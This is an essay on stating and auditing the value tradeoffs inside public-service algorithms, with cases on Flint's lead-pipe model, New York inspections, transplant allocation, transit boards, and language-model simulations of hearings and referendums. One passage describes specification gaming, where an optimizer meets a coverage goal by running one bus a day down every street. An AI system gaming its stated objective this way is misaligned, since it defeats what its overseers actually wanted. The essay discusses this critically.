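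The two sides also had different ideas of a fair comparison. The modellers compared possible schedules with one another, while parents compared next year's start time with this year's, and the proposed schedule did badly on the parents' comparison in most schools. Publishing the policy's priorities did not prepare parents for the list of new times, which showed each family exactly what it would lose.

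### Digging for lead in Flint

Flint, Michigan, had to replace thousands of lead and galvanised steel water pipes after contaminating its water supply in 2014. Its records didn't reliably show which homes had them, and the only sure way to find out was to dig. A team led by Jacob Abernethy and Eric Schwartz trained a model on the age, value and location of homes, and on what crews found as they dug. The model estimated each home's chance of having a hazardous pipe, and the city sent crews first to the homes most likely to have one.

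In 2017 crews checked 8,833 homes and found pipes to replace at 6,228 of them, or about 70%. In 2018 the city hired the engineering firm AECOM to manage the work, and the firm stopped using the model. Mayor Karen Weaver wanted crews to work in every ward and to check every home on the blocks they chose. By mid-December crews had dug at 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567, or about 15%.

Some of the drop was inevitable, even with a good model, because the 2017 crews had already replaced many of the easiest pipes to find. A direct test would have compared homes chosen by the model with homes chosen by ward during the same months. But the model still identified homes likely to have lead, and some of those homes waited while crews dug in newer neighbourhoods.

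The argument for Weaver's rule was that residents who have been drinking contaminated water may not trust a prediction that their pipe is copper, and a dig that finds copper gives them an answer. The city could have decided that certainty for everyone was worth finding fewer lead pipes that year. But it never published how many fewer it would accept, so residents learned how much the policy had reduced the number found only when outsiders compared the numbers of digs and lead pipes.

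In March 2019 a revised legal settlement with residents and advocacy groups required Flint to use the model again. The city eventually had to check nearly every home anyway. When Michigan officials announced in July 2025 that the work was finished, crews had replaced nearly 11,000 pipes and checked more than 28,000 properties. The 2018 dispute was therefore about which homes to check first. Because there was enough money to reach everyone, the model's advantage was that households with lead pipes got them replaced sooner.

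### Response times in New York

Spreading work evenly across Flint was expensive because lead was concentrated in some neighbourhoods. In New York, Liu and Garg found that fairness can come with little loss of efficiency when neighbourhoods face similar risks. They worked with the city's parks department on two decisions: how many inspectors to assign to each of the five boroughs, and which kinds of damage inspectors should see first. Together, these decisions determine the response times the city can promise.

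The researchers measured efficiency by the promised response time across the city, with riskier incidents counting for more. They measured equity by how badly the worst-served borough did on the same scale. They set the objective and varied the weight on equity to see the effect.

A simplified version of their queuing formula shows why equity can be cheap. If a borough can inspect C incidents a day and receives λ (lambda) reports a day, the response time it can safely promise to meet 90% of the time is

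days = 2.3 ÷ (C − λ)

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. Suppose a large borough gets 10 reports a day and a small one gets 5, all equally risky, and the city can make 18 inspections a day.

| How the city divides 18 inspections | Large borough's promise | Small borough's promise | Average over all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to reports (12 and 6) | 1.15 days | 2.30 days | 1.54 days |
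| For the shortest average (11.8 and 6.2) | 1.31 days | 1.85 days | 1.49 days |
| For equal promises (11.5 and 6.5) | 1.54 days | 1.54 days | 1.54 days |

Promising both boroughs the same wait lengthens the average wait by only 3% compared with the most efficient division of staff. The seemingly fair option of staffing in proportion to reports makes the small borough wait twice as long and doesn't shorten the average wait, because a small team has less spare capacity to absorb a busy day. If reports in one borough were much more dangerous than in the other, promising equal waits would sacrifice more efficiency.

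The real department gets more reports than it can inspect, so this formula doesn't apply directly. Liu and Garg instead simulated its daily decisions using past reports and inspections. Borough budgets tuned to 2019 data performed better in later years than the department's actual decisions. Adding an equity goal to the optimizer made little difference, since an efficient plan already avoids long delays in any one borough. Moving all the inspectors into a central team, which the department was considering, brought only a modest further gain.

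These findings came from simulated inspections, so they don't show how inspectors would behave under the new budgets. They also don't cover repairs, which may cost different amounts in different boroughs. Liu and Garg discussed and refined their results with the department, but there is no confirmation that the city adopted their budgets or response times. Department staff had told them that the existing promises were too inaccurate to guide the work, so the tradeoff New York had already published had little influence on inspectors' work.

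### Correction and refusal

Stating the tradeoff changed the decision most clearly for lungs. The committee could see that distance made up 81% of the old ranking, and it chose a far lower figure. The published formula also made the blood type problem easy to fix once OPTN found it, because the board only had to replace three numbers. But OPTN found the problem by counting transplants for each blood type, even though the formula had been public for more than a year and anyone could have calculated the 0.455 points from it.

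Counting results also mattered in Flint, where the city returned to the model after people compared the number of digs with the number of lead pipes found and a legal settlement required it. Boston's parents could judge their city's plan without a formula or a count, because each family could see its own school's new start time months before it took effect. They were therefore able to stop the plan before it harmed anyone or helped any teenagers.

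In the 2025 lung dispute, the experts who had helped choose the published formula's weights could not stop the board from changing them. But they could see exactly what the board had changed, and opponents could cite the change, the committee's vote and the expiry date in their objections.

Four cases can't show that stating a tradeoff causes any of these outcomes. Researchers or journalists wrote about each case because something interesting had happened, and agencies that published a weight and heard no more about it are hard to find. The cases also differ in ways that could explain the results on their own. Federal rules require OPTN to review its policies, while Boston had no comparable process for testing its schedule. Lung patients are few and very ill, whereas Boston's many parents could meet within days. Houston's transit board stated its split and went ahead with a new bus network,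 so publishing a number doesn't always lead to rejection. A fairer test would compare similar agencies that do and do not publish their weights, and record what happened in all of them.

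## Who should set the weights, and should they be public?

Nobody has yet shown that publishing a tradeoff improves a public service, but one argument for publishing doesn't depend on results. In *Welcome and Manifesto*, the post that introduced the Human Transit blog, Walker argues that every transit agency divides its money between ridership and coverage, openly or not, and that citizens and their elected officials are entitled to a clear explanation of that value judgment. Walker also warns that people sometimes use technical detail to shut others out of a transit debate. An unpublished weight inside an optimizer shuts residents out more thoroughly than jargon does, because they can't tell there is a tradeoff to debate.

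For example, Petrone (2026), in *PRT riders reckon with looming proposed bus route changes*, interviewed Lequay Fuller, who takes Pittsburgh's 20 Kennedy bus four or five times a week to see her girlfriend. The far end of the route averages about three riders a day, and the plan proposed in August for the city's new bus network would have removed her bus entirely. Fuller can hardly dispute the ridership count, and she can dispute how much weight the agency gives a rider at the end of a quiet line relative to a rider on a busy street only if the agency has stated it.

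Walker's firm earns its living by helping agencies hold such debates, which is one reason to take the critics seriously.

### Reasons for leaving the weights unstated

In their 1978 book *Tragic Choices*, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt examined how societies ration things that people need to stay alive. According to the Kirkus Reviews review of the book, Calabresi called such decisions "tragic", and many of them test a society's values. Calabresi and Bobbitt argued that a society that believes life is beyond price can't openly put a price on one without damaging that belief, so it looks for arrangements that obscure the choice, such as a panel that gives no reasons. Politicians seem to feel this pressure. Morton (2014), in *Aversion to health inequalities in healthcare prioritisation*, finds it hard to imagine a health minister announcing that a year of healthy life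 for a smoker counts 80% as much as one for a non-smoker.

Hiding the choice comforts everyone else, but the people who lose from it can't contest what they can't see. Calabresi and Bobbitt acknowledged that concealment makes a society less honest. Concealment is also harder to keep up when software makes the choice, because its decisions leave a record. Stewart and colleagues recovered the implied weights of the old US lung transplant rankings from the rankings alone. The argument for concealment also fits transplants much better than buses, since few people believe that a bus stop is priceless.

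In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, the economist Diane Coyle defends vague policy goals on practical grounds. People who disagree about whether prison is for punishment or reform can still agree on sentencing guidelines. A government can set rules for emergency business loans without deciding whether saving jobs matters more than getting its money back. Someone has to make that choice before an algorithm can hand out the loans, and arguing over it may destroy the compromise. Coyle and Weller add, in *'Explaining' machine learning reveals policy challenges*, that some of the hardest problems in explaining such systems concern the accountability of the organisations that use them rather than the technology.

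Coyle's main example supports publishing the aim more than it supports leaving it vague. When the pandemic cancelled UK school exams, the government used an algorithm to award grades. It gave the most weight to matching each school's past results, so it marked down strong pupils at schools with weak records. It left out small classes, which spared many private school pupils from this. The aim was to prevent grade inflation, but the government hadn't said so beforehand, and Coyle thinks statisticians might have warned of the consequences if it had. The government abandoned the results after a few days of uproar.

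Vagueness helps people agree on a single decision, because board members can vote for the same bus network for different reasons without reconciling them. But a program that ranks applicants every day, or redraws the network after each budget cut, needs explicit weights, and if the board won't choose them, a programmer will. A board that wants to preserve a vague compromise should keep that decision out of the software. Coyle also doubts that openness about objectives can settle conflicts where people distrust the institution, as many distrust the police or welfare offices. Publishing the weights may therefore do little to settle such conflicts, but a distrusted agency is unlikely to earn trust by hiding its priorities.

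Another worry is that a weight can look more precise than it is. A weight of 51 boardings per point of coverage combines a rough ridership forecast with a board's rough feelings. But a board rarely needs the exact number. In the earlier example of networks A, B and C, a board using a weighted sum only had to decide whether a point of coverage was worth more or less than 100 boardings. An agency can publish a range of weights and the plan that each part of the range leads to, which residents will find easier to argue about than a single figure.

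Applicants may also game published weights. If a housing list gives extra points for an eviction notice, some tenants may ask a friendly landlord to write one. Secrecy doesn't prevent this, because caseworkers and lawyers soon learn what works and tell their clients. Applicants without such help then fall behind. It is usually better to publish the weights and award points only for facts that staff can verify.

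Software can exploit a stated goal too. An optimizer told to keep every resident within half a mile of a bus route could meet that goal by running one bus a day down every street. *Limits of value transparency in machine learning* lists this problem, called specification gaming, as one of three ways values enter machine learning systems, along with the choice of problem and the choice of which errors to risk. The paper concludes that explaining values afterwards works well only for the choice of problem, and that specification gaming is a serious difficulty even when values are stated in advance. So a board should examine the plans a formula produces before approving the formula.

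The strongest objection for a poor city is that a debate about weights distracts people from the size of the budget. Moon and Guha warn against assuming that an efficient ranking tool lets an agency do "more with less". A council that spends a year debating whether a group's weight should be 50 or 40 may never ask why it has 40 places for 100 people. Pittsburgh's plan was "cost-neutral", which Petrone links to stalled state funding. In Des Moines, Iowa, the choice between frequency and coverage came with a 10% service cut, according to Strong Towns' *The Transit Tradeoff No City Can Escape*.

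Stating a tradeoff clearly can also help an agency argue for more money. Dufalla (2026), in *PRT's bus route 'refresh' could have short shelf life*, reported that Pittsburgh's transit agency hoped its redesign would build support for more funding in Harrisburg, the state capital. Without that funding, the agency could have to cut weekend rail and late-night service as early as 2028. But legislators could take a smooth redesign as proof that the agency can manage on its current budget. To guard against that, the agency could show what a larger budget would buy next to the options it can afford now.

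On balance, the objections justify publishing ranges, checking plans and keeping some one-off compromises informal, but none of them justifies hiding a weight that software applies to people every day.

### Who sits on transit boards

If the weights are public, somebody has to answer for them. The choice of that person or body should depend on whether the public has given it the authority to decide, whether it understands the consequences, and what it is likely to favor.

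Transit boards have the clearest authority to set the weights. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022) explains that board members adopt budgets, hire the chief executive and make the final decision on service levels, often with less scrutiny than city councillors get. But voters choose few of them directly. Keep RTD Elected's *Transit Board Composition*, a campaign page, counted 31 directly elected seats, or 6% of the total, which implies a little over 500 seats. State governors filled 13% of seats, and only 2% were reserved for experts or riders. The campaign has a stake in these figures, but they fit Walker's description in Human Transit's *Just “Prioritize Ridership”*, where local elected officials or their appointees decide on service and residents shout at them to save their bus stops.

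Transit boards also represent riders poorly. TransitCenter's *Who Rules Transit?* (2022) examined boards in 11 large US cities. Governing reported that, on average, 75% of riders lived in the central city, but the city received 40% of board appointments. In New York, the figures were 88% and 18%.

The right share is less obvious. Philadelphia has 38% of the residents in its transit agency's area, 71% of the riders and 13% of the board seats. Allocating seats by population would give the city about three times as many as it has, and allocating them by ridership more than five times as many. Suburban taxpayers who help pay for a service can fairly ask for a say in it even if they never ride. That argument doesn't apply to some suburbs of New Orleans, Richmond and Savannah, which Governing found had seats even though they neither paid into the system nor received service.

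A board with a suburban majority would probably favour coverage, because it brings buses to quiet suburbs, but the evidence that a board's membership changes service is limited. Harvard GSD's *Transit Board Decision Making* describes a preliminary analysis of service changes early in the pandemic. Boards with more women tended to distribute the changes more equitably, but the researchers found no relationship between equity and a board's racial make-up. A correlation in one emergency doesn't show that the women on the boards caused the difference, and the result doesn't address where members lived.

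Some cities have changed their transit boards. Planetizen describes how advocates in Cincinnati campaigned for years against a board whose members mostly didn't use transit. They got half of its meetings moved to the evening, when people with day jobs can attend, and regular bus riders now have seats on the board.

### Other people who could decide

Professional planners know the most about what a weight will do, but they have the weakest claim to choose it. They also have interests of their own. In the exercise that helped set the lung weights, respondents from organ procurement organisations, unlike the others, did not rank efficiency low. They may have understood better than the others how hard it is to move lungs, or they may have wanted to make their own work easier.

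The people who attend public hearings aren't a fair sample either. Political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick studied the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts and found that older people, men, homeowners and longtime residents were more likely to speak. Speakers also opposed new housing far more than the public did. Cho and Wu describe something similar in transit. When Boston's transit agency held virtual hearings on its bus redesign in July 2022, elected officials spoke first, and then each resident had a few minutes. Most residents asked the agency to keep their own route, and the format didn't require them to say which route should lose its buses instead.

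A citizens' panel avoids some of these problems. Organisers pick a few dozen people who together resemble the population and give them time to question experts. NICE, the body that decides which treatments are worth funding in England, put moral questions to a Citizens Council of 30 people for more than a decade. Panel members learn far more than survey respondents do, and they have no route or clinic of their own to defend. But whoever writes the briefing can influence the answer, and voters can't remove a panel that gets it wrong. Panels are therefore better suited to advising on the weights than to setting them.

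People who depend on a service know what losing it would do to them, and ridership figures don't record this. WPXI's *Conflict between PRT, Trafford Borough leaves residents in limbo* (2026) reported that a blind man near Pittsburgh feared he would lose his bus to work and have to walk in the dark along a road without sidewalks. Liku and Dufalla (2026), in *PRT board says yes to bus route refresh*, reported that riders with disabilities raised similar concerns before the board approved the route plan in November. They counted 20 routes cut and 14 added. Whalen (2026), in *Pittsburgh approves ‘enormously unpopular’ bus route overhaul*, reported a drop from 95 routes to 87, but neither count shows how many people are in the blind man's position.

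These riders have a strong claim to be heard but a weaker one to set the weights for everybody, because they tend to defend the service they have. People who would depend on a bus that doesn't exist yet are not part of the discussion. An agency can protect existing dependent riders by guaranteeing a minimum level of service, and can look for people who lack service by asking clinics, employers and schools who can't get to them.

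Courts have legal authority but rule on one dispute at a time. In 1995 an English appeal court refused to order a health authority to pay for a girl's leukaemia treatment, because the judges thought a court should not decide how to divide a limited budget among patients. Courts are better at enforcing limits, as in Flint, where a 2019 settlement required the city to resume using its model for finding lead pipes. US law also restricts which goals an agency may pursue, since optimising for equal treatment of racial groups is illegal in some settings.

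Each candidate is good at part of the job. A board that voters can remove, at least indirectly, should take the final vote. Its staff should calculate the effects of each option, and the board can use a panel or survey to learn how the public sees the choice. A court can then hold the board to the rule it adopted.

A vote by the right body can still be unfair if it is carried out badly. Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, proposed four conditions for fair rationing in health care in the late 1990s:

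- The decision-maker publishes the decision and the reasons for it.
- Fair-minded people would accept those reasons as relevant to the service.
- People can appeal, and the decision-maker revises the policy when new evidence appears.
- Somebody enforces the other three conditions.

The US lung score does fairly well on this test. OPTN published its formula and reasons, and it changed the points for blood type when the results showed a problem. The UK liver score did badly on appeals, so a 2025 review recommended creating an appeals process. Boston's school committee published its priorities for start times, but the city had no procedure for parents to challenge the schedule, so they could only protest.

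The test doesn't determine what the weights should be. A health service could meet all four conditions whether it gave age a high weight or none, because fair-minded people accept reasons for both. Daniels and Sabin designed the test for cases where people can't agree on the right answer but might agree on a fair way to reach one.

### How to ask people for a weight

Asking for the weight directly is the simplest method and often the worst. Morton proposes that analysts treat the health gained by each group as a separate goal, calculate all the plans on the Pareto frontier and let the minister pick one. Suppose one plan gives a rich district 100 extra years of healthy life and a poor district 60, while another gives them 80 and 70. A minister who chooses the second plan gives up 20 years in the rich district to gain 10 in the poor one, and so values a year in the poor district at least twice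 as much. The minister doesn't have to announce the weight, but anyone with the list of plans can work it out from the choice.

Morton also explains why two common shortcuts can go wrong. One is to award points for equity. In an illustrative scoring system from an earlier study, a treatment earned 40 points for addressing a disease of the poor, while inpatient care for acute schizophrenia scored 5 points in total. A useless treatment for a disease of the poor could therefore outrank effective care. The other is to reserve a minimum amount of spending for one group, which can force a health service to buy ineffective treatments to meet the target.

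Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Be Fair*, put a similar choice to the public. People who miss a court date in the United States can go to jail, and some miss it because they have no transport. The researchers imagined a public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, offering free rides, and simulated the results using its past cases. If the office had used an $80,000 budget purely to maximise appearances, it would have spent an average of $7.40 per white client and $5.38 per Vietnamese client, because Vietnamese residents tend to live farther from the courthouse and their rides cost more.

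Their formula adds up the value of rides and appearances and subtracts a penalty:

score = value of rides and appearances − λ × gap in spending between groups

λ (lambda) is the weight on equal spending. The full formula has a penalty for each group, measured against average spending per person. To find λ, the researchers suggest showing policymakers a series of comparisons and choosing the value that best fits their answers.

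They then asked 136 Americans about an invented place where half the residents were Black, half were white, and the Black residents lived farther from the courthouse. The vast majority were willing to get fewer people to court to give more rides to Black residents. On average, Democrats and Republicans both chose to give Black residents about half the rides, but people within each party disagreed widely.

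A second poll, in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023), used a simulation of 10,000 people with court dates and a $10,000 budget for rides. The most efficient plan got 730 more people to court and gave Black residents about 30% of the rides. Giving them half the rides got 710 more people to court. Of 144 respondents, only 19% chose the most efficient plan. The most common choice was an even split, and the average share chosen for Black residents was 55%.

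These answers imply a weight. Moving from 30% of rides to 50% means 20 fewer appearances, an average of one per percentage point. The loss per point grows as the share rises, and if the curve is a parabola, the last point before 50% means about two fewer appearances. A respondent who stops at an even split therefore treats a percentage point of equality as worth at least two people getting to court.

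The formula doesn't fit respondents who gave Black residents more than 50% of the rides. Once the groups get equal rides, moving more to Black residents lowers appearances and widens the gap again, so no penalty on the gap can lead to that choice. These respondents may have wanted to make up for past disadvantage, or for the longer journey. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that their method can aim at a different target share instead. An analyst who assumed everyone wanted equality would have misread many of the answers.

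The poll has limits. Giving up 20 of 730 appearances is a small loss, and people might choose differently if equality meant giving up 200. The town was invented, so none of the respondents' own court dates were at stake. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues call such surveys one input into a decision and say it is difficult to identify the right people to ask. The average also doesn't show how much people disagree. A town where half the people want 30% and half want 80% has the same average as a town where everyone wants 55%.

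Even so, the polls are further evidence for showing people complete plans, since respondents could choose one without understanding λ.

### Hearings with simulated residents

Public hearings are slow and attract an unrepresentative crowd, so researchers have begun to simulate them with language models. Cho and Wu use their AGORA framework to study how much a bus network would change if different people attended the hearing. A simulation makes this possible because it can repeat the same hearing with, for example, eight different audiences.

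Cho and Wu created 64 fictional residents with incomes, ages, disabilities, home districts and usual ways of travelling. They drew meetings of eight people from them according to eight patterns of attendance. One pattern was roughly representative, and the others favoured affluent older people, car owners, poor and disabled residents, people who depend on transit, retired homeowners, downtown professionals, or regulars from advocacy and planning groups. The language model GPT-4.1-mini wrote each resident's criticisms and votes. In each of up to eight rounds, a planning agent proposed a set of routes, software calculated the results, the residents criticised the plan and scored it from 0 to 1, and the agent revised it.

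In half the runs a plan also had to pass three acceptance gates, which are floors and limits that it must meet:

- The residents' average vote had to be at least 0.55.
- No more than 20% of trips could go unserved.
- No group's service could fall too far from the average. The share of unserved trips, for example, could differ by at most 25 percentage points.

If no round produced a plan that passed, the program returned the best one it had found. Cho and Wu ran each attendance pattern ten times, with and without the gates, on the same 15-stop and 30-stop test networks they used for their design programs.

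The audience made no statistically significant difference to average outcomes on either network. On the 15-stop network, the gates narrowed most of the differences between audiences. The table gives the lowest and highest median results among the eight audiences.

| 15-stop network | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger cost | 17.1 to 17.9 | 16.7 to 17.2 |
| Trips with a direct route | 72% to 78% | 77% to 80% |
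| Unserved trips | 0% to 2.2% | 0% to 0.1% |
| Operator cost | 122 to 136 | 129 to 142 |

The gates set no limit on operator cost, and the range of operator costs barely changed. The gates rejected most plans on the 30-stop network, where only 25 of the 80 runs produced a plan that passed, compared with 73 of 80 on the smaller network. The usual obstacle was the limit on unserved trips, which was still 20%, while typical plans for the larger network left about 24% unserved. An agency that borrows a floor from another city could have the same problem.

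Simulated deliberation also changed the plans. Without it, the program used weights based on the residents' preferences to pick one of 11 published plans for the smaller network, and it picked the same plan for all eight audiences. After deliberation, operator cost fell by more than half, but the share of trips with a direct route fell from 99% to about 78%. The equity-weighted program, which held no hearings, did better than the representative meeting on passenger cost, operator cost and direct trips.

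Cho and Wu conclude that the design of the process matters more than who takes part, but their evidence is limited. Every audience began with the same plan, and the number of changes per round was capped, so the audiences had little room to reach different results. Ten runs of each pattern could easily miss a modest effect. One language model, GPT-4.1-mini, also played all eight residents, and Cho and Wu cite research showing that models often respond weakly to instructions about a character's demographics. Real car owners and bus riders may disagree far more than the simulated residents did.

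The AGORA paper also suggests that representative simulated residents could be a safeguard when an agency can't get a balanced audience. Representative meetings tended to produce smaller gaps between groups, but the correlation between how skewed a meeting's incomes were and the size of the gap was only 0.11, which could easily be chance. AGORA is better used as the paper describes it, as a tool for testing how sensitive a process is and not as a copy of real meetings.

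### Why a simulated vote is not consent

In *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making*, Yan, Dai and Nie (2025) simulated a referendum instead of a hearing. Language models voted on 27 policies for funding public transport, covering every combination of three bus fares, three sales tax rates and three driver fees. For Chicago, one agent represented each of the city's 77 community areas. Each agent received the travel times and costs that a conventional transport model predicted, then ranked its top five policies.

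The winning policy depended on which company's model did the voting. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, a policy with a 1% sales tax, a $0.75 fare and a $0.50 driver fee won all ten rounds. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5, the same policy with a 0.5% sales tax won six of ten. When the researchers gave the agents local data on income and transit use, the two models no longer shared any winning policy.

In both cities, the winning policies had lower taxes than the conventional model recommended. That model's policy with the highest total benefit had a 1.5% sales tax in both Chicago and Houston, while GPT-4o's agents chose 0.5% for Houston in every round. Yan and colleagues suggest that the agents may be reflecting local politics, but they did not compare the votes with real residents' opinions, so the agents could equally be repeating a stereotype of Houston.

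The 77 separate neighbourhoods may not have added much either. With local data, GPT-4o's neighbourhood agents cast more varied votes than agents told to act as an average Chicagoan, but both groups chose the same winners in the same number of rounds.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may predict people better. That would make the simulations more useful, but even perfect prediction would not turn simulated votes into consent. Residents who vote for a sales tax or a longer walk to the bus have to pay the tax or walk the extra distance, while simulated agents give up nothing. Residents can also refuse, as Boston's parents did, and officials have to deal with the refusal. If an agency dislikes a simulated answer, it can reword the prompt and run the vote again.

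Before a real consultation, staff can still use simulated residents to look for objections they haven't thought of, or to find out whether a proposed floor would reject almost every plan. An agency that does this should publish the prompts, label the results as forecasts, and test them against real answers where it can. One simple test would be to show simulated residents the two maps from Milwaukee's recent survey and compare their answers with the real ones.

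## How can outsiders check that a system follows the tradeoff it states?

Software can apply different weights from the ones a board approved in a public vote. A programmer may add up goals in mismatched units, staff may relabel routes, or the people who carry out the plan may skip parts of it, as procurement organisations did with the US lung list. Journalists, auditors and riders' groups rarely see the code, but they can usually see the decisions and often work out the weights from them.

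### Working back from decisions

Outsiders can start from the consequences of an organisation's choices and look for a rule that would have led to those choices, whether or not anyone there ever used it. The economist Daniel McFadden applied this method to the California Division of Highways' choice of freeway routes in *The Revealed Preferences of a Government Bureaucracy* (1976). He tested what form of cost-benefit calculation fitted the Division's choices, how heavily it seemed to count indirect costs and benefits, and whether politics influenced the routes.

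In the earlier example, network A has 10,000 boardings a day and covers 50% of residents, B has 7,000 and covers 70%, and C has 6,000 and covers 90%. If a council picks A without explaining why, outsiders can still infer that it values a point of coverage at no more than 100 boardings, because it turned down C and gave up 40 points to keep 4,000 boardings. Turning down B sets a looser limit of 150. If the council picks C instead, it must value a point at 100 boardings or more.

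A single choice gives only an upper or lower limit on the weight, but later choices can narrow the range. Suppose the council that picked A then reroutes a bus, losing 120 boardings to cover another 2% of residents. This implies that each percentage point of coverage is worth at least 60 boardings, so the weight lies between 60 and 100. A published weight of 75 fits both decisions, but one of 150 does not. If the council then refuses a change that would lose only 40 boardings per point, no single weight fits all three decisions. The council may have changed its mind or had an unrecorded reason. Statistical versions of the method allow for such inconsistencies by adding a random error to each option's score, then finding the weights that make the whole record most likely.

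If the council picks B, no weight can explain the choice, as the earlier example showed. An auditor shouldn't assume the council was careless, because a coverage floor of 60% or 70% would also have led to B. So would a ridership floor of 6,500 boardings, since B has the most coverage of any network that meets it.

Or the formula may lack a goal that the council cared about. Perhaps, for example, only B stops at the hospital. B comes closest to winning at a weight of 100, where it trails by 1,000 boardings, so the hospital stop would have to be worth at least that much. The auditor can ask the council which explanation is right, then check whether its next decision fits that explanation.

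Weights inferred from an agency's past decisions may explain only some of those decisions. *The barely revealed preference behind road investment priorities* (Fridstrøm and Elvik, 1997) analysed how Norway's regional road officials ranked competing projects. Costs and benefits had statistically significant but small effects on the rankings. Officials gave more weight to cost than to benefit, and they preferred small projects to large ones with the same ratio of benefit to cost. The models explained a fairly small part of the rankings. An auditor who publishes implied weights should therefore also publish how many of the agency's actual decisions those weights reproduce.

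### Favouring a group, or expecting it to gain more

A system may put one group first because it gives its members more weight or because it predicts they will gain more from the same help. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) separated these two reasons in a study of PROGRESA, an anti-poverty programme that Mexico launched in 1997. The programme paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about $20 at the time, if their children went to school and the family saw a doctor regularly. Within poor villages, officials ranked households by a poverty score based on income, occupation, housing materials and similar information.

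The government had introduced the grants in stages. Of 506 villages in the evaluation, 320 chosen at random started in 1998 and the other 186 in 2000, so the researchers could measure the grants' effects by comparing the two groups. They focused on 7,767 households that had both a child aged 5 or under and a child aged 6 to 16. On average, the grants raised consumption by about 16% and slightly reduced young children's sick days, but had little effect on school absences.

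From these data they predicted how much each household would gain. Then they gave each household a score:

score = household's weight × (1 + the sum of each outcome's value × the predicted effect on it)

The 1 represents the value of giving the grant whatever its effects. A household's weight depends on its income, its size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and schooling of its head. The researchers treated the official ranking as a series of picks, in which the first household comes from the whole list, the second from those left, and so on. The chance that a particular household goes next is

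exp(its score) ÷ the sum of exp(score) for every household still on the list

and a computer searches for the weights that make the real order most likely. The table compares the raw ranking with those implied weights. The figures are on a logarithmic scale, where a positive number means the characteristic helped a household.

| Characteristic | Effect on ranking | Implied weight |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household | +0.61 | −0.17 |
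| Income (logarithm) | −0.24 | −0.19 |
| Each extra household member | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Head finished middle school | −1.01 | −0.73 |

The ranking gave extra weight to poor, large and less educated families. A household whose head had finished middle school counted about half as much as an otherwise identical household whose head had not, and doubling a household's income lowered its weight by about 12%.

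Indigenous households ranked far higher than others, but they also gained far more, mainly in consumption. Suppose a grant would raise consumption by 0.3 on the log scale (about 35%) for an indigenous household and by 0.1 (about 11%) for another. With the estimated value of consumption, 6.07, the part of the formula in brackets is 2.8 for the first household and 1.6 for the second. Reducing the indigenous household's weight by a sixth lowers its result to about 2.4, which is still higher than the other household's.

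The lower weight for indigenous households is the least certain result. It turned positive when Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of logarithms, and also when they used only the list of eligible households instead of the full ranking. In both versions it was still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking alone would suggest. The safer conclusion is that the programme didn't give indigenous households a higher weight, and may have given them a lower one.

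The method can also compare two versions of a rule. When Mexico revised the poverty score in 2003, the implied weight on indigenous households became slightly positive (+0.06), while the weight against higher incomes shrank from −0.19 to −0.07. A 2023 survey of Mexican residents gave almost the same weights, +0.07 and −0.07. A legislature could ask for this comparison before it approves a revision, since the method needs only the proposed ranking and an estimate of who would benefit.

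VoxDev's *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, suggests that civil society groups could run such a "value audit" without officials' permission. A local charity could audit a vaccine plan, for example, and bring the results to a public hearing. The hard part would be estimating the benefits, because most city services lack a large randomised experiment like PROGRESA's. Transit is easier, because an outsider can use the timetable and a census to calculate which jobs and homes a network reaches.

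### Why several sets of weights can fit the same decisions

A classifier is a program that sorts people into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, proved that for any decisions a classifier reaches by minimising its errors, some set of weights on how much each person counts would make those decisions the best possible. For a division to be the best one, people who would gain more from extra help must have lower weights. Suppose one more clinic hour would do twice as much good for one patient as for another. If the clinic has divided its hours in the best way, the first patient must count half as much, because otherwise moving an hour from one to the other would improve the weighted total.

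An auditor who can give every person a separate weight can always find weights that fit the system's decisions, even if those decisions were made by lottery, so finding such weights is no evidence that anybody intended them. For a yes-or-no benefit, many sets of weights fit, because each approved person's weight times their gain only has to exceed the same product for everyone refused. An audit is informative only when it restricts what the weights can depend on, as the Mexican study did by limiting them to five characteristics.

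An analyst needs a way to tell whether a household ranks highly because the system favours it or because it is expected to gain more. If every fact that affects a household's gain could also affect the weight the system gives it, weights alone could explain the ranking. Björkegren and colleagues avoided this by assuming that the programme's weights did not depend on fine details of a family's make-up, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34, although these details do affect how much the family gains. That assumption is plausible for a poverty programme, but an analyst can't confirm it from the ranking.

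Leaving a characteristic out of the weights causes a different error. If officials favoured one ethnic group and the analyst ignored ethnicity, the bias would look like a preference for people with that group's typical income. An auditor should therefore include the characteristics that people suspect of influencing decisions, as well as those that are supposed to influence them.

Errors in the estimated benefits can make it look as if no weight explains a choice, or hide the fact that none does. If network A would really have 7,800 boardings instead of 10,000, then B is the best network at any weight between 40 and 50, and the council's choice of B can be explained without a floor. To judge what a council intended, an auditor needs the forecasts it had when it voted. The Mexican results stayed much the same when the researchers estimated benefits by a more flexible method and corrected for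 measurement error, but a charity with a few hundred households might get much less stable results.

Fairness rules inside a classifier also change the implied weights. A common rule limits the gap between two groups, for instance in the share of qualified applicants that the system approves. Hu and Chen found that tightening such a limit can leave both groups worse off. Suppose a program approves 50 of 100 people in one group and 30 of 100 in the other, and a tighter limit reduces those numbers to 40 and 25. An auditor who checked only the gap would record an improvement, because it narrowed from 20 points to 15, even though 15 people lost a place and nobody gained one.

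### Testing the software

An auditor with access to the optimizer should first run it with the published weights and inputs. If it doesn't produce the published plan, or one that scores about the same, the statement is wrong or incomplete.

The next step is to change one weight at a time. Raising the weight on coverage should never reduce coverage, and the reason takes two lines of algebra. Let plan P be the best at weight w and plan Q the best at a higher weight v. Then

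R(P) + w × C(P) ≥ R(Q) + w × C(Q)

R(Q) + v × C(Q) ≥ R(P) + v × C(P)

where R is boardings and C is coverage. Adding the two and cancelling gives (v − w) × (C(Q) − C(P)) ≥ 0, so Q covers at least as many people as P. If an auditor raises the weight and coverage falls, then either the search is missing better plans or the number labelled "coverage weight" controls something else.

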